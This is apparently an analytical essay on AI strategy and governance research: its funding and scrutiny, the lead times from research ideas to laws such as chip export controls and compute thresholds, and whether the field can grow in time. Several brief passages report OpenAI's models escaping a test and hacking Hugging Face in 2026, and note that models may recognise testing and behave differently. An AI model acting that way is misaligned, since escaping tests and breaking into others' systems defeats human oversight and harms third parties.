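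Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the work. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their limitations in some detail, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. Navaie classified the papers alone, and with such a small sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. These were technical papers, whose experiments other people can at least try to repeat, and it is harder to say what replicating a strategy essay would involve.

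Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure for safety research, with a procedure for deciding when information is too hazardous to release. The aim is to let independent reviewers inspect and challenge a claim even when some of the evidence must stay confidential. Strategy researchers could do something similar. For example, they might publish the argument and conclusions of a study of data centre security, but let only a few outside experts read the part that describes weaknesses.

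Forum discussion provides some of the scrutiny that journals would. Readers of McAleese's headcount found several faults in it, and he publicly acknowledged many of them. Ord's reply to the just-in-time approach was more useful than many referee reports, and everyone could read it. Academic review in computer science also has serious problems, including overworked reviewers who have ChatGPT do their reviews.

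The people who comment on a forum are mostly people who already like it. *Disciplined iconoclasm* recommends academic publishing to effective altruists partly because it exposes ideas to people outside the movement. *Against EA community received wisdom on practical sociological questions* argues that the movement has wrong beliefs about the value of experience, of peer review and of its own forum, and that its members shouldn't rely on their consensus to settle such questions. Forums can also be hard to join. To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher must first win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

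### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. Recipients include universities, nonprofits and individual researchers, and much of the work is technical. The total is therefore not enough to work out what share of strategy research Coefficient Giving pays for, and there are no comparable figures for other funders in 2025 or 2026.

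Donors with ties to effective altruism also support many of the training programmes, and people move between the organisations that give and receive the money. METR, for example, has hired people who used to work at the funders Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, and at 80,000 Hours. These connections save time, but they also make it harder for a stranger with an unfamiliar idea to be heard. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to assess someone he already knew than "a random person from the internet".

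The whole field may come to share a dominant funder's view of what is important, including its mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful funder overlooks 30% of the projects worth funding. If it is the only funder, those projects get no money. With three funders who each overlook 30% independently, only about 3% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) would get none. But if the three share advisers and friends, they will tend to overlook the same projects, and having three will help much less.

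Having more funders also gives harmful projects more chances to get funding. If each of the three independently approves 10% of harmful projects, about 27% of harmful projects will get funding. In a field that handles dangerous information, funders therefore have some reason to consult one another about risky projects, even if they make their other decisions separately.

Funders may have led the field in technical safety research. Dan Hendrycks has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, "misguided", and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Others may have found the subject promising, and Hendrycks has research priorities of his own. In strategy research, Open Philanthropy paid for Rethink Priorities' survey of other people's opinions, which gave some protection against imposing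 a single view, although the foundation still decided which projects to support.

Money can also draw attention away from other approaches. Jacob Metcalf, an editor of the *First Monday* issue, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and asked how much room that leaves for other views of AI. The answer depends partly on whether other donors would fund their own fellowships if these didn't exist.

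The community lost a large funder in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund dissolved after the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. Ahmed had asked her co-authors why their study would matter if the community was gone a year later, but by 2024 she thought the community was bigger than ever. Its ideas evidently didn't depend on that one donor. But Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was still making grants throughout, so the episode doesn't show how well the field would survive without its funding.

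## How research ideas have become rules, and how long it took

Iyngkarran Kumar, commenting on the January 2022 post *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, doubted that any idea in AI governance had gone all the way from strategy research to implementation. Kumar asked for case studies and thought climate change or nuclear risk might offer better examples. Less than nine months after the post appeared, the US government restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lawmakers have since turned other ideas from the field's literature into binding duties.

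The lead time of a policy idea is the time from its first clear statement to a rule in force. In the table, a statement counts as clear if it specifies what to control or require, so a general remark that computing power matters does not count. A rule counts as in force when somebody first has to comply with it, which may be long after a president or governor signs it.

| Idea | Starting point | First duty to comply | Years |
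|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chipmaking equipment | January 2019 | October 2022 | 3.7 |
| Training compute as a trigger for duties, United States | July 2023 | January 2024 (revoked January 2025) | 0.6 |
| Training compute as a trigger for duties, European Union | July 2023 | August 2025 (enforcement from August 2026) | 2.1 (3.1) |
| Published company safety frameworks, California | September 2023 | January 2026 | 2.3 |
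| Independent audits, Illinois | April 2020 | 2028 | At least 7.7 |
| Windfall clause | 2019 | None | About 7 so far |

These ideas are all well known, most of them because somebody adopted them, so the table can't show how often research becomes policy. The starting points are also debatable, since people usually discuss an idea before they publish it.

### Chips as a point of control

CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* explains that a 2018 law told the US Commerce Department to consider export controls on emerging technologies, and that the department then announced it was considering them for AI. Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, sent the government a reply on 10 January 2019.

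In *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, Matheny (2019) advised against controlling most AI software, which is easy to copy and hard to define in law. He also called AI chips "not currently desirable" points of control. When earlier US controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer, China used processors of its own design, and the machine was the world's fastest for two years. Matheny expected controls on AI chips to have the same effect.

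Chipmaking equipment looked much more promising to him. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands made about 94% of it. The newest lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, cost $120 million each and were too large and fragile to smuggle easily.

Khan worked out the details in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (December 2019). Only the Dutch company ASML made the most advanced lithography machines, and only ASML and Nikon of Japan made the next most advanced kind. Khan argued that without foreign equipment, Chinese factories would eventually be able to make chips with features of 90 nanometres at best, whereas leading AI chips need 16 nanometres or less. He also pointed out that American export rules already listed the lithography machines, but that officials often granted licences for them and could instead refuse most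 applications by default. Clarke's term for finding the exact administrative change to ask for is "policy development".

Khan also set out the downsides. China provided 15% of ASML's revenue and 28% of Nikon's, companies might move to countries without controls, and China could retaliate.

Carrick Flynn, who in 2017 had told most people interested in AI policy to wait, had joined CSET and wrote its February 2020 recommendations. He argued that controlling chips without first controlling the equipment used to make them would encourage China to build its own factories. CSET therefore called AI chips "not yet a promising target".

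The Commerce Department announced its export control rule on 7 October 2022. *A Seismic Shift*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls it the most expansive export control action in decades. The department issued it as an interim final rule, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*. Such a rule saves months because it can take effect before the government has dealt with public comments.

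The rule departed from CSET's published advice in several ways. It covered chips and equipment at the same time and, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, also covered chip designs, which Matheny had thought too easy to steal. Khan had wanted the three equipment-making countries to act together, but the United States went first and negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese afterwards. The rule's aim also differed. Khan's 2019 proposal would have kept China dependent on imported chips, and Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, lists the security benefits of that dependence under policy aims. The 2022 rule cut China off from the best of those chips.

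However, Flynn's condition may have been partly met. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, says the first controls on equipment going to China came in 2019. If those count as the first rule in force, the lead time was under a year and CSET had barely begun publishing. The 3.7-year figure measures the time to the much broader controls of 2022.

### How much of the chip controls was CSET's doing

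Several of the researchers went on to make the policy. Ben Buchanan, who became the White House special adviser on AI, had been a senior fellow at CSET (The Cipher Brief, 2024). In an interview recorded in late 2025, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he names Khan and Tarun Chhabra among the small group who arrived in 2021 convinced that computing power was important. Chhabra had also written for CSET.

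Buchanan says many of those involved had worked out the theory in print by 2019 and 2020, and that getting the controls into place took 2021 and 2022. The lead time was therefore about two years before they entered government and a little under two years inside it. He remembers a colleague telling him in a meeting that he had worked out the theory, but they were now doing the practice. He accepts that a decision to cut a huge country off from an important technology should require a demanding process.

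This is good evidence that people from CSET influenced the rule, but it is harder to tell whether CSET's research did. The White House may have hired them because it already wanted a tougher policy on China. Buchanan also says he became convinced between 2018 and 2020, as researchers established scaling laws, which describe how AI performance improves with computing power. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 gave him more evidence in May 2020. He gives much of the credit to Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, who listened to the group when most of Washington was occupied with COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine.

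Rivalry with China had started to change policy before any of them arrived. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra says the first move was the Trump administration's action against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, describes a "continuity of action between Trump One and Biden" in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*. The release of ChatGPT cannot have contributed to the rule, because it came almost eight weeks later.

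Other bodies made similar recommendations, but they were not all independent of CSET. Matheny was a member of a federal commission on AI and national security that, according to the law firm MassPoint, recommended controls on chipmaking equipment. Researchers at FHI also took up the subject. *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (Leung, Fischer and Dafoe, 2019) discussed it in a national security magazine. Khan co-wrote a longer survey of the US government's options, *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), which thanks Flynn and Matheny for comments. Five publications by people who read one another's drafts are weaker evidence of a consensus than five independent publications would be.

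Critics of the controls also credit the researchers. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes the controls partly to Washington's growing interest in "choke point technologies" and partly to ideas about governing AI through computing power that were first popular among people working on AI alignment, and it mentions Nick Bostrom. Critics have no wish to flatter AI strategy researchers, but they may still exaggerate the researchers' influence, because a policy looks worse if it came from a small circle with unusual beliefs. The official case for the controls did not depend on those beliefs. Buchanan says the administration talked about nuclear weapons and codebreaking, and that the policy made sense without any assumptions about AGI.

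The government would probably have tightened some controls on Chinese technology whatever CSET wrote. The research more likely affected which products the government chose and how soon it was ready to act. It gave officials a short list of machines, the names of their makers, and a reason to connect the machines with AI.

The date of the first rule is also an imperfect measure of success. Buchanan says that in 2022 he would have used the technical limit the government adopted in 2023, which is based on computing performance per unit of chip area. He would also have restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, much earlier. His interviewer mentioned a chart in which exports of chipmaking equipment doubled after the controls began.

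Later presidents can also loosen a rule. *Walling Off China* (The Wire China, 2025) reports that by August 2025 President Trump was publicly considering letting Nvidia sell China a downgraded version of one of its most powerful chips. A former official who worked for both Trump and Biden told the magazine that "export controls aren't in vogue".

### Training compute as a trigger

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. It is a rough guide to what the model can do, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, so lawmakers can use it to set out in advance who has to comply.

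Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a compute threshold for licensing to the US Senate in May 2023. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung of GovAI and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies, gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of a threshold. President Biden used the same figure in his executive order of 30 October 2023. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring companies training a model above the threshold to report their plans and safety tests to the government. The lead time of about seven months is the shortest in the table. It was possible because the president could act without a new law, which also allowed his successor to revoke the order on his first day in office.

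The European Union took longer. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, had no special rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-4. In December 2023, negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ operations used in training, a tenth of the American one. The law presumes that a model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2026.

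The lead time of 2.1 years leaves out most of the legislative work because the threshold was added to a bill already in progress. The first duties on general-purpose models took effect 4.3 years after the Commission's first proposal. A research idea that starts without a bill will probably take closer to 4.3 years.

ChatGPT probably did more than any paper to make European lawmakers want rules for these models. The Commission said the Act's training-compute threshold would cover the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The Act describes training compute as one relevant approximation of a model's capabilities and lets the Commission change the number. Once lawmakers had decided they needed to separate the largest models from the rest, researchers seem to have given them a convenient way to do it.

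The matching figures in the United States suggest a closer link between the paper and the order, but they don't prove it. Some of the paper's authors worked at companies that were talking to the White House, so the number in both documents may have come from the same conversations.

### From company policies to state law

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which said what safety measures the company would need before it trained or released more dangerous models. The company said it would pause if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. ARC Evals, the testing organisation that became METR, published a general case for such policies a week later. OpenAI released its own version that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The same month, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks.

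California made the practice a legal requirement with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar requirements from January 2027.

The link between SB 53 and the earlier work is unusually well documented. In the law's findings, the legislature wrote that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that their reporting was not consistent or complete enough to protect the public. Newsom's office also credited a report by academic experts he had convened after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Researchers had helped to design the frameworks and companies had tried them out, so lawmakers could require something the companies were already doing. The companies also had less reason to fight a law that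 demanded little new work from them, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

This route has a weakness, because California's law requires a company to publish a safety framework but leaves most of its contents to the company. A developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains why. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause from the third version of its policy. The law did not require this pledge, which had been the strongest promise in the first safety framework.

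Safety frameworks therefore took 2.3 years to become law, but neither state has adopted the stronger idea that companies should have to stop when they cannot make a model safe. It helps to write down the exact proposal before measuring a lead time, because a weaker version is often adopted under the same name.

### Independent audits

In April 2020, Miles Brundage of OpenAI and dozens of co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on how developers could make claims about their systems that others could check. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* classes it as tactics research that serves several goals, including better oversight and less pressure to cut corners. The report recommended a task force to study how outsiders could audit AI systems and who should pay for the audits, but it did not ask for compulsory audits.

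Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require independent audits from 2028. That is at least 7.7 years after the report, the longest lead time of the ideas that became law. Companies and auditors have nearly a year and a half after the signing to prepare. Audits need much more preparation than a duty to publish a document because they require agreed standards and people competent to apply them, which a legislature can't create by passing a law.

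An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits from 2026, but Newsom vetoed it. If he had signed it, the lead time would have been under six years.

Of the research behind these laws, the 2020 report has the weakest claim to be the source of its rule. Auditing is a familiar idea from finance, and some lawmakers had applied it to AI before Brundage and his colleagues published the report. In February 2020, members of New York City's council introduced a bill to require independent bias audits of hiring software, and the city began enforcing the resulting law in July 2023. That law deals with discrimination, which AI ethics researchers had studied for years, and has little to do with catastrophic risk. Still, it shows that a legislator in Illinois did not need the report to think of auditing AI. Brundage later left OpenAI and founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits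 of the most advanced AI, and this advocacy may have done more for the idea than his writing did.

The security incidents of 2026 are another possible cause of Illinois's SB 315, but the dates make this doubtful. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026. Illinois's legislature normally finishes its regular session at the end of May, so the bill's text was probably settled before the attack. At most, the attack could have affected the governor's decision to sign it.

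The incidents may matter more for later rules. In September 2026, a legal commentary on Mondaq reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for third-party evaluators to check that companies keep their safety commitments, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published plans that included third-party testing. It noted that Anthropic had not submitted a major new model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing before release, which showed the limits of a voluntary system. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that companies that lobby for regulation while seeking exemptions from competition law could be "moat digging", making it harder for smaller rivals to enter the market.

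### The idea nobody adopted

Early in 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at FHI published a full report on the windfall clause, the profit-sharing promise from Dafoe's 2019 slides. They argued that a company gives up little by signing early, since it probably won't earn profits large enough to trigger the promise, and can gain goodwill from the public and its staff.

No major AI company seems to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI adopted something similar in March 2019, before O'Keefe's report appeared. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned anything above that to its nonprofit parent, but it dropped the caps in its October 2025 restructuring. The report's main argument for signing weakened as very large profits became a more realistic prospect, because promising to give them away became more expensive.

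O'Keefe, Leung, Garfinkel and Dafoe worked on both the windfall clause and *AI Policy Levers*, the survey of US government options, and Flynn worked on both the windfall clause and export controls, so their ability and connections can't account for the different outcomes. With export controls, a government department was already asking for suggestions, a law gave it the power to act, and politicians of both parties wanted to slow down a rival country. The windfall clause needed companies to bind themselves voluntarily for the benefit of people who had no say.

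### What it would take to give credit fairly

To credit research with a rule, you have to estimate what would have happened without the research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States had a 60% chance of adopting similar chip controls by the end of 2022 without CSET's work and a 90% chance with it. The research then deserves credit for raising the chance by 30 percentage points, though most people will remember the policy as its complete success. If the controls would otherwise have come in 2024, the research also made them start about two years earlier. Buchanan would value those years, since he says that a lead in computing power can at most give the country time, and that the country gets "zero points" if it doesn't use that time.

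Such estimates usually come from interviews, which are biased because officials remember their own part best, and researchers and funders like to hear that their work made a difference. Dated drafts would be better evidence. If an early government draft covered only military equipment, and a later one listed the lithography machines from Khan's paper, his influence would be hard to deny. But such drafts are usually confidential for years. Statements in the law itself, as in SB 53, are public and much harder to revise, although legislators also cite experts to support decisions they have already made.

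Even a fair estimate for the chip controls might be of little use for judging other ideas. Buchanan recalls Matheny asking whether the government could find ten more such opportunities. They later did something similar with biology equipment, and Buchanan thinks there were probably other chances with smaller effects, but he doesn't know of another on the same scale.

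## Whether the field is growing fast enough

Many people who fund or do AI strategy research worry that the field is too small, and growing too slowly, to help governments in time. The worry is an argument with four premises:

1. Good governance frameworks for advanced AI need strategy research first.
2. A shortage of researchers is what holds that research back.
3. There is a deadline, after which a framework would come too late.
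4. At its present rate of growth, the field will miss the deadline.

The argument fails if any one of these premises is false. If each had an independent 70% chance of being true, the whole argument would have only a 24% chance of being sound. There could still be good reasons to hire more researchers even if the field isn't about to miss a deadline.

### Whether policy has to wait for strategy

Flynn made the clearest case for doing the research first. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, he reported wide agreement in his community that it was too early to propose concrete policies, apart from a few robust recommendations. He listed questions nobody could yet answer with confidence, such as whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, how to regulate autonomous weapons, and whether careful developers should still be liable for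 accidents. He also pointed out that people who have just persuaded a legislature to pass a law can't easily ask for the opposite.

Waiting also has risks. Flynn thought the research might take so long that people would have only a very narrow window in which to act on it. Scholars of technology call this kind of difficulty the pacing problem or the Collingridge dilemma, and *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) applies both ideas to AI. The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules meant to govern it. The Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980, is that governments can still change a technology's course while it is new but can't yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is very expensive. A faster legislature would ease the pacing problem,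 but it would still face the Collingridge dilemma, because some effects only appear when people use the technology.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by 40 scientists and other experts, describes a similar "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence before they make major decisions about AI, but the evidence lags so far behind the technology that it may arrive too late to use. The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and suggests three ways to get evidence sooner:

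- tests in which AI systems carry out realistic tasks, since many systems now get nearly full marks on standard question sets
- interpretability research, which looks inside models for hidden dangerous behaviour
- tracking what systems do after release, including reports of serious incidents

Each has limits. Some models may recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently, and governments mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. Better measurement would answer only some of Flynn's questions. A government could learn from it that a model can break into computer networks, but not whether a national AI laboratory would be good for the country.

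António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, took the opposite view from Flynn's when he launched the report, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Two arguments for acting early are that governments learn from running a policy and that political opportunities don't last.

The EU's AI Act is evidence for both sides. A New York Times report of September 2026 calls the law a "cautionary tale". Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament, said that when the parliament adopted it in 2024, members couldn't even imagine what AI can do now. The Act generally exempts research and testing that companies do before they release a model in Europe, so it was unclear whether the law applied when OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face. By 2025, papers such as *AI Behind Closed Doors* had covered the risks of AI that companies use internally, which was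 too late for the original law but more than a year before the attack.

Because the EU acted, it now has officials working on AI safety, a scientific panel, and powers to demand information from companies and order them to fix problems. Someone who agreed with Flynn could say that the EU should have waited, but filling a gap in the Act should be easier than creating all of this from nothing. Still, the delays to the Act's rules on high-risk uses show that even an existing law can lose political support.

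Whether a government should act now or wait for more research depends on how easily it can undo a mistake and how likely it is to still be able to act later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule adopted today has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Its average value is 6 − 4 = 2 units. After two years of research, lawmakers would choose correctly 90% of the time, raising the average to 9 − 1 = 8 units, but there is only a 50% chance that they could still pass a rule. Waiting is therefore worth 4 units, twice as much as acting now. If lawmakers could repeal a bad rule quickly enough to halve the harm, acting now would be worth 6 − 2 = 4 units, about the same as waiting.

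Some proposals are less of a gamble than this. Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Washington advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argues in his 2025 forum series *An Activist View of AI Governance* that researchers already know enough to recommend several. All of them would require a company to consult an outside party, such as an auditor, insurer or regulator, before releasing a model that cost $1 billion. He estimates that even a strict system would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million. If the system had a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, and each life were worth $1 million, it would be worth $1 trillion.

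The 0.1% figure is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out any chance that the rules would make a catastrophe more likely. Green-Lowe considers several ways the rules could backfire, such as driving companies abroad or protecting the largest ones from competition, and finds none convincing. He also points out that Muehlhauser, who had found little agreement on goals in 2021, was tentatively recommending some policies by 2023.

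The need for strategy research therefore varies by policy. Audits and incident reports mostly produce information, and a government can change the requirements later, so there is little reason to delay them. A national superintelligence project or a treaty to halt AI development would be much harder to undo, and experts still disagree about whether either would help. Flynn's advice still makes sense for such decisions.

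### Whether researchers are what is missing

Much research remains to be done. Barnett and Scher's agenda contains about 400 questions, and the field has perhaps 50 to 100 full-time-equivalent strategy researchers, or four to eight questions for each. Some of this work is urgent. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies said that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI development deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to create them. More researchers could help design those tools.

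Green-Lowe thinks the money should go elsewhere. Using job titles on public websites, he counted about 202 full-time-equivalent AI governance researchers in the United States and fewer than 60 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He ranks activities by their distance from the people who can change AI companies' incentives:

| Steps removed | Activity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Government | Passing a law that penalises reckless developers |
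| 1 | Advocacy | Persuading a member of Congress to support it |
| 2 | Drafting | Writing the bill |
| 3 | Commentary | Arguing about where to set a compute threshold |
| 4 | Theory | Classifying the risks of AI |

Green-Lowe thinks research on a policy has no effect until somebody drafts the policy and somebody else persuades politicians to adopt it. The value of a researcher therefore depends on how many advocates can use the results. A good briefing paper is worth far more to a movement with a thousand advocates than to one with sixty. He would like most people in the field to work in advocacy, with perhaps 10–20% of them drafting policies.

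Green-Lowe's count is approximate, and he didn't publish the list of names behind it. It leaves out civil servants, most professors, the staff of Epoch AI and the ten people at his own organisation. It treats advocacy and research as separate jobs, although he allows for some overlap. If every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy, and was half as effective at it as a full-time advocate, the ratio would still be almost three to one. Green-Lowe also had an interest in the conclusion, since the series begins by asking for donations to the Center for AI Policy, which was running out of money.

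The ratio alone doesn't show that the field has too many researchers. In a simple economic model where research and advocacy each bring diminishing returns and neither achieves anything without the other, a ratio of 3.6 to 1 would be right if a 1% increase in research did 3.6 times as much good as a 1% increase in advocacy. That seems unlikely for a simple measure such as legal protection for whistleblowers. Green-Lowe says that at least five congressional offices were surprised to learn in December 2024 that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers, and telling them this required no further research. A ratio that high is more plausible for the question of whether to threaten another country's data centres, where successful advocacy for the wrong policy could start a war.

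The New York Times report supports Green-Lowe's view that research isn't the main obstacle. Based on more than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts, it attributes governments' slowness to domestic politics, limited technical knowledge, rivalry between countries and the fear of falling behind. After a meeting on AI in September 2026, the European Commission's leaders were still asking whether stricter rules would harm Europe if other countries didn't adopt them. More research might help them answer that, but it couldn't make the United States or China cooperate.

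The report's best example is a bill to require safety testing of AI models. In April 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, read Anthropic's warning that its new model, Mythos, was too dangerous to release to the public. She approached Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a master's degree in AI, and they quickly drafted the bill. Five months later it had not come to a vote. Some members wanted to wait until after the November elections, and others didn't want to restrict an industry that President Trump had promised to leave alone. Companies also lobbied hard, but nobody in the article says that Congress was waiting for a study.

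However, members argued over the details, and the sponsors revised the bill several times. A well-tested draft might have saved some time. Researchers also have to do their work before an opening appears, because few politicians will wait a year for a paper after a crisis. The 2022 chip controls were possible partly because the officials who designed them had worked out the theory years earlier.

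The interviews suggest a shortage of government staff who understand AI, rather than of researchers. The European Commission's AI safety unit has only about 40 people, and the EU appointed its scientific panel of 60 experts only in June 2026. The United Nations panel says that most governments, even in rich countries, lack the technical staff to understand AI and adapt their rules to it. Training programmes in AI strategy could supply some of these staff, but only if their graduates take government jobs, and those graduates would then no longer count as researchers. Having more researchers would speed up the research, but it probably wouldn't have got Trahan's bill through Congress.

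### How soon is too late

The deadline could be the day a company automates its own AI research, the day an AI system escapes human control, or the day so many people depend on AI that governments can no longer impose new rules. These events might be years apart, and forecasters usually predict something else, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, is one of the shorter forecasts. It has AI taking over AI research during 2027, though the team said at publication that their median dates were somewhat later. Their April 2026 update estimated that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. The Forecasting Research Institute got much longer forecasts when it surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with very accurate records of prediction, in April and May 2026. The median expert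 gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The two groups are forecasting different things. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. A system could automate AI research or run a dangerous cyberattack long before it met that standard in law, accounting and fiction writing. A government that used 2050 as its deadline would therefore prepare too late for many of the risks that strategy researchers study.

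Even the long forecast leaves a good deal of risk in the near term. An 80% chance of arrival by 2100 and a median of 2050 imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and some of that 40% falls in the next ten years. The institute also says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Policymakers also have to allow time for turning research into rules, which usually took two to four years for the laws in the previous section. If the deadline is the end of 2028, most of the research behind a new law should have been finished between 2024 and 2026. If the deadline is 2047, researchers have until the 2040s.

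Late rules can still help. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, their first agreement to limit nuclear weapons, in 1972, 27 years after the first bomb. It helped, although the world had already come close to nuclear war. The comparison is weaker for AI that improves itself or evades control, because a nuclear weapon does not act on its own while diplomats negotiate. For more ordinary harms, such as fraud or bias, late rules can usually still do a lot of good. The idea of a strict deadline therefore applies much more to loss of control and permanent seizures of power than to AI policy as a whole.

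### Whether a slowdown would move the deadline

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained that the world had to deal with AI through a "slow and rickety policy apparatus" (Business Standard, 2026). In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up (Amodei, 2026). According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he favours checkpoints over an open-ended pause. Under this approach, a developer whose model reached a certain level of ability would need evidence of particular safety properties before developing it further or releasing it.

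Amodei would use the extra time from a slowdown for better company operations, alignment, interpretability, and testing. He doesn't list strategy research, so the field would gain time but not necessarily money or staff.

Amodei's follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), was published on 30 November. It proposed legislation and listed steps that Anthropic was already taking. The company had planned to start the main training run for its next flagship in November but put it off until January, a delay of six weeks or more. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the delay, and Amodei promised to extend the pause if security hadn't improved enough by January. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to research the abilities of the next one. La Nación's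 *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, to stop models from developing their own successors without human involvement.

These delays are short compared with the time it takes to make policy. At 30% growth a year, a field of 500 people gains about 15 in six weeks. If three more generations of models appear before AI can automate AI research, and the law adds 90 days after each, the deadline would come about nine months later. That is longer than the lead time of President Biden's compute threshold, but much shorter than that of any law in the previous section. An open-ended checkpoint could delay the deadline much longer, because a company that couldn't show its model was safe would have to stop.

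One company's delay also does little if its competitors carry on. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours with their own proposal for flexible limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence. In the SiliconANGLE guest column *Pacing AI won’t solve the governance gap* (2026), Emre Kazim doubts that such restraint will last, because companies can accept outside inspectors and still compete on speed, whereas an agreement to slow down goes against their commercial interests. Those interests have grown at Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion on the stock market less than two weeks before the follow-up appeared. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes a more basic objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out very well if everyone does their job.

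The usual objection to an American slowdown is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't copy and learn from American work. Some of their progress would therefore slow down too. The article considers two policies:

- Limiting American companies' computing power, or their use of AI to automate research, would cost the United States part of its lead but probably not all of it.
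- Making companies hold back finished models for longer would probably preserve the lead, because Chinese developers would also have to wait for new models to learn from.

Only the limits on computing power or automated research would move the deadline very far. A company that holds back a finished model can still use it to build the next one, unless a rule like Amodei's waiting period prevents this. ChinaTalk's conclusion makes it more plausible that the United States could slow down without a treaty. But that conclusion depends on estimates of how much Chinese companies gain by following American ones, and a slowdown would give the Chinese companies a strong reason to find substitutes for what they now gain that way.

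A lasting slowdown would itself require research. Somebody has to choose the thresholds, decide what counts as proof of safety and find ways to detect cheating. One signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* warned that a badly designed system could make things worse. If governments wait for these tools before slowing AI down, the slowdown won't give the people building them any extra time.

### What growth rates can and cannot show

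At 30% a year, the safer of the growth rates discussed earlier, a field doubles in about 2.6 years. The 500 people in McAleese's count would grow to about 1,100 in three years, and the 50 to 100 strategy researchers among them to 110 to 220. If the field kept adding about 65 people a year, as it did between 2022 and 2025 according to the yearly figures in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, it would have only about 700 people after three years.

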